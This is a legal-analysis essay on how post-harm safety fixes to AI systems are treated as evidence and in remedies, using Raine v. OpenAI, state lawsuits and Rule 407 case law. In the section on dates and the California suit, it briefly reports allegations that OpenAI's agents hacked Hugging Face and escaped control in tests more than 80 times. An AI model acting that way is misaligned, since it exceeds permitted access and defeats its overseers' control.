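# How fixes made after a dispute begins should count in AI accountability

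## What a later fix is and which legal questions it touches

A later fix is any change to an AI system, its warnings or its availability that is made after a harm and would have made that harm less likely. Most later fixes add a guardrail, a measure that limits what the system does or who can use it. AI developers make such changes often, partly because they update their systems constantly and partly because an accusation gives them good reason to act quickly. Courts and regulators then have to decide how much weight to give the change. The injured person may take it as an admission that the product was unsafe, and the developer may offer it as proof that nobody needs to supervise the company. Lawyers developed rules for this problem in disputes over machinery and cars, long before chatbots existed, and the rules differ because they apply to different legal questions.

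### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows most of the difficulties. Adam Raine was a 16-year-old student in California who began using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, according to the *First Amended Complaint* filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco on August 26, 2025.

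On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Metz, in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*, reports that after the suit the company announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts that notify parents when the system detects that a teenager may be in distress.

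On October 22, 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards before the death. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) traces the change through the company's written guidelines for the model. In July 2022 the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to stay in the conversation but never encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 the company introduced a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm, though it kept the instruction against encouraging it. The lawyers date the two revisions to May 8, 2024, and February 12, 2025, and they say that after the second one Raine went from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. The timing is weak evidence that the revision caused the increase, since a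 teenager in growing distress might have turned to the chatbot more often under either set of guidelines.

According to the lawyers, the amendment also moved the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. Its lawyers said that the chatbot had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that Raine had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault with everyone else. In a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

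If OpenAI would have made these changes anyway, they reveal little about what it thought of the lawsuit. OpenAI did announce safeguards for minors after the Raines had asked the court to order such safeguards, but that sequence doesn't rule out that it would have made the changes anyway. The family also has a second kind of evidence, which does not depend on any later fix. If OpenAI had a stricter rule in 2022, the family can cite it to argue that a stricter rule was possible in 2025.

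### What a developer can change, and how fast

A chatbot developer can choose from at least six kinds of fix. The times below are rough estimates, and careful testing can lengthen any of them.

| Fix | What changes | Rough time to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program checks messages and blocks some of them | Hours to days |
| Changed instructions | The standing text that the model receives before each conversation | Minutes to days |
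| Retraining | The model itself, through further training on new examples | Weeks to months |
| Age check | Who gets in, or which version of the product a user sees | Weeks to months |
| Alert | Who else learns of a dangerous conversation, such as a parent | Weeks to months |
| Withdrawal of a model | Whether anyone can use the model at all | Hours |

Engineers can add a filter quickly because they don't have to change the model. The Raines alleged in their first complaint that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Government reported. Age checks and alerts take longer, mostly because someone has to decide how to estimate a user's age, how to link a parent's account to a child's, and how much distress should trigger a message. In August 2026, a year after the Raine suit, OpenAI introduced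 ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls.

"Changed instructions" covers changes that take effect at different speeds. Engineers can edit the text that a model receives before each conversation, and the edit takes effect almost at once. But Ostrovsky describes the guidelines at issue in *Raine* as guidelines for training, and a new training guideline does not change the chatbot's behavior until it has been applied in training. The date on a revised document may therefore differ from the date the product changed for users, and a lawyer comparing the timing of a change and a harm needs the date it changed for users.

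Even the slow items on this list are fast beside the redesign of a physical product. A carmaker with a weak part has to design a new one, test it, change the tooling and find the cars it has already sold. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls, so one change can reach every user without anybody bringing anything in for repair. (This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model for download, because it cannot alter or withdraw the copies that other people hold.)

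This speed causes problems for both sides. A developer that added a safeguard in a week will struggle to argue that adding it before the harm would have been too slow or difficult. But a company can remove a software guardrail as easily as it added one, and the Raines say a company did this in 2024 and 2025.

Frequent updates also make it hard to say which change was the fix. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI lists the models behind ChatGPT: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, a series built for reasoning, and the GPT-5 family, including GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Any of the newer models might handle a conversation about suicide better than GPT-4o did. If it does, it is a later fix in a case about a GPT-4o user's death, even if OpenAI built it to write better code. The definition depends on what the change would have done if made earlier,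 and the developer's motive matters only for some of the legal questions below.

### Five dates

Nearly every rule about later fixes depends on the order of five events: the harm, the developer's knowledge of the danger, the complaint or official inquiry, the fix, and the ruling. The harm comes before the fix by definition, but the developer can learn of the danger at almost any point. The Raines allege that OpenAI's executives knew of the danger before they launched GPT-4o. Another developer might learn of a harm only from the complaint.

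In *Raine*, the harm and the start of the dispute were more than four months apart, though people often treat "after the harm" and "after the dispute began" as the same thing. Had OpenAI introduced parental alerts in June 2025, they would have come after the death and before the suit. The US evidence rule on later repairs would treat a June fix and a September fix alike, because it counts from the harm. The difference would matter a good deal to a judge deciding whether a defendant stopped its conduct only to escape a court order, since the suit was already pending in September. Some regulatory laws use other dates. A cure period, which gives a company a fixed time to correct a violation without penalty, runs from official notice, and credit for self-disclosure usually depends on whether the company came forward before the regulator found the problem.

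An official inquiry can add another cutoff date for deciding whether a fix was voluntary. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 over this and similar incidents, two months after announcing an investigation. A safeguard added in October would have come after that announcement but before the lawsuit, so whether it was "voluntary" would depend on which date is the cutoff.

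The same fix can also come after one person is harmed but before another is. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, describes a set of cases that all allege GPT-4o is defective. OpenAI introduced parental alerts after Adam Raine's death, so they are a later fix in his case. For a teenager harmed after that, the alerts would already have been part of the product, and the argument would be about whether they worked.

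### Five questions

A court or regulator that has the dates straight still has to know which question it is answering. There are five.

1. Was there fault or a defect? Fault usually means negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability a maker answers for a defective product even if nobody can prove carelessness. The defect may be a design defect, a flaw in the plan of the product that makes it unreasonably unsafe, as opposed to a mistake in making one unit. It may also be a failure to warn, where the product lacked adequate notice of a danger that its maker knew of or should have known of.
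2. How much compensation does the injured person or the family deserve?
3. Should the court also punish the company? Punitive damages are money on top of compensation, meant to punish and deter.
4. Does the court still need to issue an order? An injunction is a court's command to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys faces sanctions.
5. How large a penalty should the company pay to the state? A civil penalty is money that a company owes the government for breaking a law, whether or not anybody receives compensation.

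The Raines' complaint raises most of these legal questions. Four of its seven claims allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law. The sixth, for wrongful death, concerns the family's own loss, and the seventh, a survival action, carries on the claims that Adam Raine could have brought. The parents want both damages and an injunction. Civil penalties come up mainly in suits by governments.

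Suppose the parental alerts work well. The question of defect concerns ChatGPT as it stood in April 2025, before the alerts existed, so they cannot have made it safer then. At most, they suggest that OpenAI could have built them earlier, an inference that US evidence law restricts. They also don't change what the parents lost, so they give no obvious reason to lower the parents' compensation. They have some bearing on punishment, because a company that repairs a danger promptly may need less deterring, although a prompt repair does not excuse an earlier decision to run a known risk. They matter most to the injunction, because a judge has little reason to order alerts that already exist, provided that OpenAI will keep them. A regulator setting a penalty may treat the repair as a mitigating factor, which lowers the sum but leaves the finding of a violation in place.

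So the same alert can rightly count for nothing on compensation and for a lot on the injunction. It is a mistake to assume that the answer to one question also settles the other, but both sides have an incentive to do so. When several states sued in October 2026, OpenAI pointed to its "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections that exist today", in a statement that *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reproduces. This is a serious reply to a request for court-ordered safeguards, but it hardly answers the charge that an earlier ChatGPT, without those protections, hurt someone. Plaintiffs make the opposite mistake when they treat the introduction of parental controls as an admission of fault.

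### The suits now pending

Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of suits against OpenAI. On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve California cases, including *Raine*, under one judge (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. By August, the judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, whose suits also name Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more suits filed in San Francisco on October 14, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated proceeding.

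Governments sued OpenAI later, and Florida was the first state to do so, on June 1, 2026. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued the same month. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Texas followed on October 23 with what Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes as a consumer-protection case. California sued on November 16, bringing the number of states suing the company to at least eleven.

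In the state suits, unlike in *Raine*, a later fix can be part of the alleged wrong. Bernard and Hendrix read the eight October complaints as mainly charging that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. Florida's lawyers begin their complaint by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls with the words "Not so." A company that adds a guardrail after a death and then advertises it has made a new statement to consumers, and a state can sue over that statement if the guardrail works less well than advertised. The relevant period for that claim starts on the day the company began to promote the guardrail.

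California's case is about testing more than chatbots. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during tests. The state has sued for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, and for violations of the Unfair Competition Law. It wants money and an order to stop the risky activity. Barmann reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families in San Francisco still did not know on December 1, 2026, whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all.

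## Whether a court may treat a later fix as proof of fault

In most American courts, an injured person cannot use a later fix, which lawyers call a "subsequent remedial measure", to prove that the defendant was at fault. Federal courts follow Federal Rule of Evidence 407, and most states have a similar rule. The ban covers only some uses of the evidence, so whether it applies depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, the ban may apply to some claims in a complaint but not others.

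### How Rule 407 works

A judge who applies the rule has four questions to answer.

1. Did the change come after the harm? If it came before, the rule does not apply, even if the company had already sold the product.
2. Would the change have made the harm less likely?
3. What does the plaintiff want to prove with it? The rule keeps the evidence out if the purpose is to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning or instruction.
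4. Does the plaintiff have some other purpose? Then the judge may let the evidence in. The rule gives impeachment as an example, which means undermining what a witness has said. It also gives ownership, control and the feasibility of precautions, but only if the defendant disputes them.

The exceptions give plaintiffs considerable room to use later fixes as evidence. Suppose a developer's chief engineer testifies that in March nobody could have built a system to detect suicidal users. If the developer released one in May, the plaintiffs' lawyer can use it to contradict the engineer. Judges tend to read this exception narrowly, because nearly every defense witness testifies that the product was reasonably safe and nearly every fix contradicts that a little. A fix can also be used to show control, which matters when one company builds an app on another company's model. If the model's developer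 blames the app maker for the safety settings and then changes those settings itself, the change is evidence of who controlled them.

Feasibility, meaning whether a safer design was possible at the time of the harm, will probably matter most in AI cases. A developer can keep evidence of a later fix out on this ground by conceding that a safer design was possible, but then the plaintiff no longer has to prove it.

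A developer that calls a safeguard possible but unwise presents a harder case. OpenAI might argue, for example, that alerts to parents would have stopped some teenagers from talking about their distress. Maryland's highest court considered a similar defense in *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997). A patient had died after doctors stopped a blood thinner before heart surgery, and the hospital then changed its practice. The surgeon testified that restarting the drug would have been unsafe. The court held that this was a judgment about competing risks, which did not put feasibility in dispute, so the jury could not hear about the new practice. A developer that argues only about trade-offs might keep its fix out of evidence in the same way.

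Even when Rule 407 does not bar evidence of a fix, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. But Rule 407 limits only what a plaintiff may use as evidence, so a family can still describe the fix in its complaint and demand the company's internal documents about it.

### Why the rule exists

Law professor Cynara Hermes McQuillan, in *Limiting Limited Liability* (2022), traces the rule to 19th-century court decisions. In 1892 the US Supreme Court called the matter settled in a case about a machine that a company had altered after an accident. Congress adopted Rule 407 with the rest of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, apparently without debating that rule.

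The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. First, a repair is weak proof of fault, because a careful company may make one after a pure accident or an accident that the injured person caused. The committee quoted an English railway case, *Hart v. Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway* (1869), in which Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which McQuillan considers more important, is that people may put off repairs if a court can hold them against the people who made them.

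The first of these reasons fits routine chatbot updates very well. A developer that changes its product every few weeks is not admitting fault when it changes it again. The reason fits less well when a developer adds a filter for one kind of conversation a few days after a complaint about that kind. Even then, the filter is mostly evidence of what the developer believed after reading the complaint, while negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done with what it knew, or should have known, before anyone was hurt.

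The second reason rests on a guess about how companies respond to an evidence rule. A company that faces dozens of lawsuits and several state governments already has strong reasons to fix its product, and the rule may not add much to them. But a small developer that has received one complaint might well hesitate if its lawyer warns that any change will look like an admission.

The rule's original text mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. Strict liability suits became common in the 1970s, and federal courts then disagreed about whether the rule covered them. Most federal appeals courts held that it did, but the Eighth and Tenth Circuits disagreed. A 1997 amendment adopted the majority view by adding product defects and the need for a warning to the list of what a later fix cannot be used to prove. It also clarified that the rule covers only changes made after the harm.

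### California's different rule

*Raine* and the cases coordinated with it are in California's state courts, which use section 1151 of the California Evidence Code instead of Rule 407. Section 1151 bars evidence of later "remedial or precautionary measures" as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. It is much like the federal rule before 1997 and does not mention product defects.

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff was hurt in an accident involving a vehicle with an aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to malleable iron. The court allowed the jury to learn of the switch, reasoning that the section's term "culpable conduct" implies blame, which a strict liability claim does not require. The court also doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous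 just to keep evidence of a fix out of a trial, because that would lead to many more injuries and lawsuits and damage its reputation.

Judge Richard Posner answered this for a federal appeals court in *Flaminio v. Honda* (1984). If a repair can help the plaintiff win, Posner reasoned, the company has less reason to make it, whether the claim is called negligence or defect. This seems right, but it weakens the case for both rules. If *Ault* is correct that mass producers will make repairs regardless, they will do so when the claim is negligence too. The *Ault* court's reading of "culpable conduct" can explain why California treats the two claims differently, but its argument about incentives can't.

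*Ault* still appears to be good law. The California Supreme Court extended it to later warnings in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), and the legislature has not copied the federal amendment of 1997.

*Raine* combines strict liability and negligence claims. Suppose the parents offer OpenAI's parental alerts as proof that the earlier ChatGPT was unsafe. On the two strict liability claims, *Ault* and *Schelbauer* would let the jury consider the alerts. On the two negligence claims, section 1151 would forbid it. It would also forbid using the alerts to show the kind of culpable conduct that punitive damages require. The same 12 people would hear about the same alerts, and the judge would instruct them to think about the alerts for some of the questions on the verdict form and not for others. (Psychologists have tested in experiments how well jurors manage this sort of thing.)

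Either side could try to avoid this problem. The family could drop its negligence claims, which would make the instruction unnecessary. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the alerts altogether under California's version of Rule 403. But evidence like this would often be hard to exclude in design cases because of how California defines a defect. Under one of the state's two tests, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury weighing them considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. A working alternative that the same company built a few months later is useful evidence on both questions.

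All of this assumes that ChatGPT is a product. Strict liability applies to products, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts. In the Los Angeles litigation over social media addiction, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products for this purpose, but allowed negligence claims to go ahead. The first jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, and Kuhl refused a new trial in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). If the judge in the OpenAI cases took the same view of chatbots, the families would lose both their strict liability claims and the *Ault* route for showing a jury the later guardrails.

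The choice of court also matters, because a federal court hearing a state-law claim generally applies federal rules of evidence. If the Raines' strict liability claims were in federal court, Rule 407 as amended would bar the alerts as proof of a defect. A defendant that moves a California case to federal court may therefore gain a more favorable evidence rule.

Rhode Island has gone further than California. Its Rule 407 makes evidence of later measures admissible, even in negligence cases. A Rhode Island judge can still exclude evidence of a fix that has little to do with the case, but the plaintiff does not first have to show that the evidence serves a permitted purpose. Maine had a similar rule but later switched to excluding such evidence.

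### Whether the fix must respond to the injury

Rule 407 applies to measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely". The wording does not require a connection between the measure and the injury, but federal courts disagree about whether to require one anyway. This may be the most important dispute about the rule for AI, because developers make many changes for many different reasons.

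In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), the Seventh Circuit decided that a company's motive for a later change is irrelevant to whether evidence of the change must be excluded. Denise Chlopek had worn a cooling device continuously after toe surgery, and the tissue was so badly damaged that doctors had to amputate most of the toe. The manufacturer later added a warning against using the device for more than 12 hours a day. Chlopek argued that the warning was not a remedial measure because the company had not added it for safety reasons. The court ruled that it was enough that the warning would have made the injury less likely.

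A federal trial judge in Ohio, Edmund Sargus, took the opposite view in *In re Davol* (2021), a test case for more than 16,000 suits over hernia mesh. The plaintiff, Steven Johns, wanted to show the jury how the manufacturers had responded to a 2017 audit by the Food and Drug Administration. Johns also wanted to use a study they had begun because of a new European regulation. Sargus held that Rule 407 requires "some sort of causal connection" between the injury and the measure, and found none, since Johns's injury had prompted neither the audit response nor the study. Sargus reasoned that without such a requirement, the rule could exclude a measure taken ten years after an injury.

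Judge Sargus found that Rule 407 did not apply, but he still excluded the audit evidence because the case concerned the companies' conduct up to 2015 and the audit would probably have confused the jury. He admitted the study to show that the companies could have run long-term clinical tests before Johns's first surgery.

McQuillan prefers the approach in *Davol*, arguing that the *Chlopek* reading leads to absurd results because it lets a company keep out of evidence almost any change it makes after an injury, as long as the change would have helped prevent it. Requiring a link between the change and the injury keeps the rule to its purpose of encouraging people to repair the danger that hurt someone. Defendants can still object that the evidence is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, as the *Davol* defendants did with some success.

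*Chlopek* has more authority, though, because it is an appellate decision that binds the trial courts of its circuit, while *Davol* is one trial judge's ruling. Other courts are split, and the Fifth Circuit has ruled both ways. In *Mills v. Beech Aircraft* (1989), it excluded a revised aircraft manual even though nobody knew the reason for the revision. In *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006), it held that the rule does not bar evidence of measures taken merely to improve a product.

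The *Mills* court also said that people usually don't know why a company changed a design. The reasons are even harder to know with AI, because an update to a chatbot may combine a new filter, better training data and a change in tone, and the employees who worked on it may each have had a different purpose. To find a link, a judge would have to examine the employees' messages and plans, possibly for dozens of updates.

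A stronger objection to requiring a link is that it would reward developers for waiting until someone complains. Suppose two developers' chatbots each hurt someone in March. One developer adds a filter in April as part of its regular safety program, without having heard of the injury. The other does nothing until it receives a complaint, and then adds the same filter. Under *Davol*, Rule 407 protects only the second developer.

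One could object that the law gains nothing by protecting a careful developer that would have added its filter anyway, so the second reason for the rule doesn't apply. The legal scholars Mark Boyko and Ryan Vacca, whom McQuillan cites, asked in 2007 whether a fix by a defendant that knows of no injury is "remedial" at all, and proposed amending the rule's text. But a developer with millions of users knows that someone may already have been hurt, and its lawyers can worry about how a safety update will look in court without a particular plaintiff in mind. The first reason for the rule also applies especially strongly to scheduled fixes, because they are even weaker proof of fault than fixes made in response to a complaint.

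It is also unclear what the fix has to be linked to. OpenAI announced its parental alerts after the Raines sued. Suppose the Raines had sued in federal court, and so had another family whose child was harmed a month after Adam Raine died. If the fix must be linked to each plaintiff's own injury, the other family could use the alerts as evidence because their child's injury did not prompt OpenAI to build them, while the Raines, whose suit may have prompted them, could not. It would make more sense to ask whether the developer was responding to the same kind of danger. That test would cover most targeted guardrails and leave out changes made for unrelated reasons, though the judge would still have to work out why the developer made each change.

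### A worked example

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot every two weeks. Ana is injured on March 10 after a long conversation about self-harm, and the developer does not hear of it. On April 7 it releases a filter it had scheduled in January. Ana complains on May 20, and on June 16 the developer adds a second filter, aimed at conversations like hers. On July 2 a similar conversation injures Ben. Both filters would have made Ana's injury less likely. Ana and Ben sue for negligence and for a design defect under strict liability, and want to tell the jury about the filters to prove their claims.

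In the table, "out" means the rule on later fixes excludes the filter as proof of fault or defect. "In" means only that this rule does not exclude it. A judge could still exclude it on other grounds.

| Claimant and rule | April filter, scheduled | June filter, after Ana's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, federal court following *Chlopek* | Out | Out |
| Ana, federal court following *Davol* | In | Out |
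| Ana, California court, negligence | Probably out | Out |
| Ana, California court, strict liability | In | In |
| Ana, Rhode Island court | In | In |
| Ben, any of these courts | In | In |

Ana's injury came before both filters. Under *Chlopek*, that is enough to exclude them, since both would have helped her. Under *Davol*, Rule 407 still excludes the June filter, because her complaint prompted it, but not the April filter, which had nothing to do with her. The developer could argue, though, that a filter planned in January is poor evidence of anything it did wrong in March. The plan itself may be more useful to Ana than the filter. No rule on later fixes excludes it, because it existed before her injury, and it may show that the developer knew of the danger two months before she was hurt.

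In California, evidence of the April filter is probably inadmissible on Ana's negligence claim. Section 1151 covers "precautionary" as well as remedial measures, which suggests that a fix need not respond to a particular injury. Under *Ault*, evidence of both filters is admissible on the defect claim.

Neither filter is a later fix for Ben, since both came before his injury. He can cite the June filter to show that the developer knew of the danger, and then argue that the developer did too little. The developer can cite the same filter to show that it acted quickly. If the developer adds a third filter in August, that filter will be a later fix for both of them.

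If one jury heard both cases, the judge would have to tell jurors to consider the June filter in Ben's case but disregard it for some of Ana's claims. The coordinated cases in San Francisco could raise this problem if the court ever tried several together, because the plaintiffs were harmed at different times while OpenAI kept changing one service.

The example leaves out most of the updates. The developer would have released seven between March 10 and June 16, and about 52 by trial if Ana's case took two years to get there. Under *Chlopek*, she could not use any update that would have made her injury less likely as proof of fault, including general improvements to the model that nobody thought of as safety measures. Sargus worried about a single measure taken ten years later, but the same logic could cover much of a chatbot's later history within a couple of years. Withdrawing the model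 might not change this. In a 2010 case about a surgical sling, a federal judge in Georgia held that why the maker stopped selling the product did not matter under Rule 407.

For each update it wants to exclude, a developer would also have to show that the change would have made Ana safer. This is awkward to argue while denying that the old version was unsafe.

### Reviews, government orders and other people's fixes

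After a serious incident, a developer usually investigates before it changes anything, and the law treats the investigation and the change differently. According to the legal reference text *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, Rule 407 covers safety devices, new company rules, employee discipline, new warnings and redesigns, but generally not reviews or studies done after an accident. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), for example, the Ninth Circuit found that a comprehensive report dated one day after a plane crash was not a remedial measure.

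If engineers at an AI company write a report on why a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, and the company then adds a filter, a federal jury may be able to read the report even though it cannot hear about the filter. The report will often be the stronger evidence, because a company can add a filter for many reasons, whereas a good report identifies what went wrong and perhaps when employees first noticed it. A drawback is that this gives companies some reason to fix a problem without writing down its cause. Some documents are hard to classify, such as the blog post OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued. A plaintiff could call the post an account of existing weaknesses, and OpenAI could call it the first step of a repair.

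If a court or regulator orders a developer to add an age check, the developer has no choice, so excluding evidence of the change does nothing to encourage it. Some courts therefore apply Rule 407 only to measures that the defendant took voluntarily. But the other reason for the rule still has some force, because an order shows what the regulator thought was necessary after the harm, which may be a poor guide to what the developer should have known before it. McQuillan leaves the question open, as did the court in *Davol*, where a government audit had prompted part of the evidence.

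A guardrail added during an official investigation, but before any order, is neither clearly voluntary nor clearly compelled. A judge who looks only at legal compulsion would treat it as voluntary, but one who asks whether the company needed encouragement to add it might not.

The case for exclusion is weakest when someone other than the defendant makes the fix. *Subsequent Remedial Measures Motion in Limine*, a sample court filing from the Maryland law firm Miller & Zois, cites a 1991 state appeals court decision which reasoned that excluding a third party's repair does not encourage the defendant to make one. It also cites a federal appeals court that agreed in 1994. An AI model often passes through several companies before it reaches a user, so third-party fixes could be common. If a company that runs a companionship app adds an age check after a teenager is hurt, a family suing the developer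 of the underlying model could probably tell the jury about it. The age check would be some evidence that the precaution was possible, though it would not prove much about the developer's own conduct.

### What the court decided in Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court applied these rules to software that a company updates over the internet. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped a phone, reached down for it and drove through an intersection into a parked car. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defect and failure to warn.

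Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to keep its December 2023 recall and all its other post-crash changes to Autopilot from the jury. The recall was a software update that, among other things, made the car alert drivers more often. Tesla began it in response to preliminary findings by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The plaintiffs conceded that the recall might be a subsequent remedial measure, so Bloom did not have to decide whether the agency's involvement took the recall outside Rule 407.

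In the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, issued on June 30, 2025, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that the plaintiffs could use the recall to show that the changes they proposed had been feasible. Bloom thought Tesla had put feasibility "plainly in dispute" by describing Autopilot as state-of-the-art. But Bloom acknowledged in a footnote that the issue appeared to be largely moot, because Tesla had written that it did not dispute the feasibility of the update.

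This result is confusing, but it shows AI developers that if they tell a jury their safeguards were the best available, the court may admit evidence of better ones they added later. Bloom took a broader view of what puts feasibility in dispute than the Maryland court did in *Tuer*. Tesla's concession should have made the recall inadmissible again, and it is not clear from the order why it remained admissible.

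The recall is only indirect evidence of what Tesla could have done at the time of the crash in April 2019. Tesla could update its cars over the internet, so it did not need to invent a way to deliver the fix, but it released the update in December 2023, more than four and a half years after the crash. OpenAI introduced its parental alerts much sooner after Adam Raine's death, so they would be better evidence of what had been possible before he died.

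Bloom treated the other changes to Autopilot more strictly. The plaintiffs could not use them to prove that Tesla was culpable, but to support punitive damages they could try to show that Tesla knew of a defect and failed to make changes. Rule 407 covers measures that a company takes, so it does not protect a company that takes none. This seems to me to suit a rule meant to encourage repairs, because it gives a company that fixes a danger more protection than one that ignores it.

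The plaintiffs wanted to use other Autopilot crashes to show what Tesla knew, but only substantially similar crashes would count as notice of the defect. Tesla wanted to exclude any that involved different hardware or software versions. Bloom put off the decision and told the plaintiffs to supply details of each crash, including the model and year of the car, the type of collision, whether Autopilot was on, and how that car's Autopilot differed from McGee's.

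Families suing a chatbot developer will probably face the same argument. To prove that earlier complaints put the developer on notice, they may have to show which model each user used, what instructions it was running under, and whether the conversations went wrong in a similar way. Frequent updates help the developer because it can point to some difference between almost any two versions. A judge would have to decide whether that difference was related to the danger.

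### When the company wants the jury to hear about the fix

Plaintiffs may also try to keep a later fix out of evidence, as they did in the social media litigation. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey sued Meta over harm to young users. Before a trial scheduled for August 2026, the states asked the judge to keep from the jury any policy changes Meta had made after they filed suit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request as overbroad, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). The denial was "without prejudice", so the states could try again with a narrower request.

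Rule 407 gave the states little help, because it bars later measures only as proof of fault or defect, and Meta would presumably want to use its changes to show the opposite. A plaintiff who wants to exclude such changes has to argue that they are irrelevant or misleading, which depends on the change and the claim. A new default setting for teenagers is weak evidence of whether Meta deceived anyone three years earlier. But it may be relevant if the states tell the jury that Meta has never done anything about the problem.

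The rule therefore gives defendants an advantage. A defendant can object when the plaintiff calls a new guardrail an admission, and it can still offer the guardrail as a sign of good faith. But a company that offers this evidence invites questions about why it did not add the guardrail earlier, and a judge is unlikely to let it avoid them by invoking Rule 407. OpenAI would have to weigh that risk if it wanted to tell a jury about its parental controls.

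The states had asked to keep the changes out of only the jury phase of a two-part trial. In the other phase, whatever Meta had already fixed could affect what the court still needed to order.

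## How jurors react to evidence of a later fix

The states that sued Meta tried to keep its later changes from the jury, while an injured person suing over a product usually wants the jury to hear about later fixes. Experiments with mock jurors, who act as jurors for research, suggest that both strategies can make sense. Evidence of a later fix made mock jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, but in one experiment it also seems to have reduced the amount the plaintiff would collect.

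### Hindsight without the fix

Even before they hear about a fix, jurors are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a harm as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* (Eberwine, 2005) reviews the research, which began with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975. In one experiment, researchers gave physicians a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Those who were told that an unlikely diagnosis was correct rated it as more probable than those who were not told the diagnosis.

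In another experiment, mock jurors considered safety measures on a railroad. Two thirds of those who knew of no accident would have let the railroad continue operating as it was. Of those who read the same description but also learned that an accident had followed, two thirds found the railroad reckless and liable for punitive damages. Judges' attitudes changed very little between the two versions, which is somewhat reassuring because a judge has to hear about a fix to decide whether the jury should.

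Jurors can reasonably conclude from an accident that such accidents are more likely than they had thought, but they are mistaken if they assume the defendant knew this beforehand.

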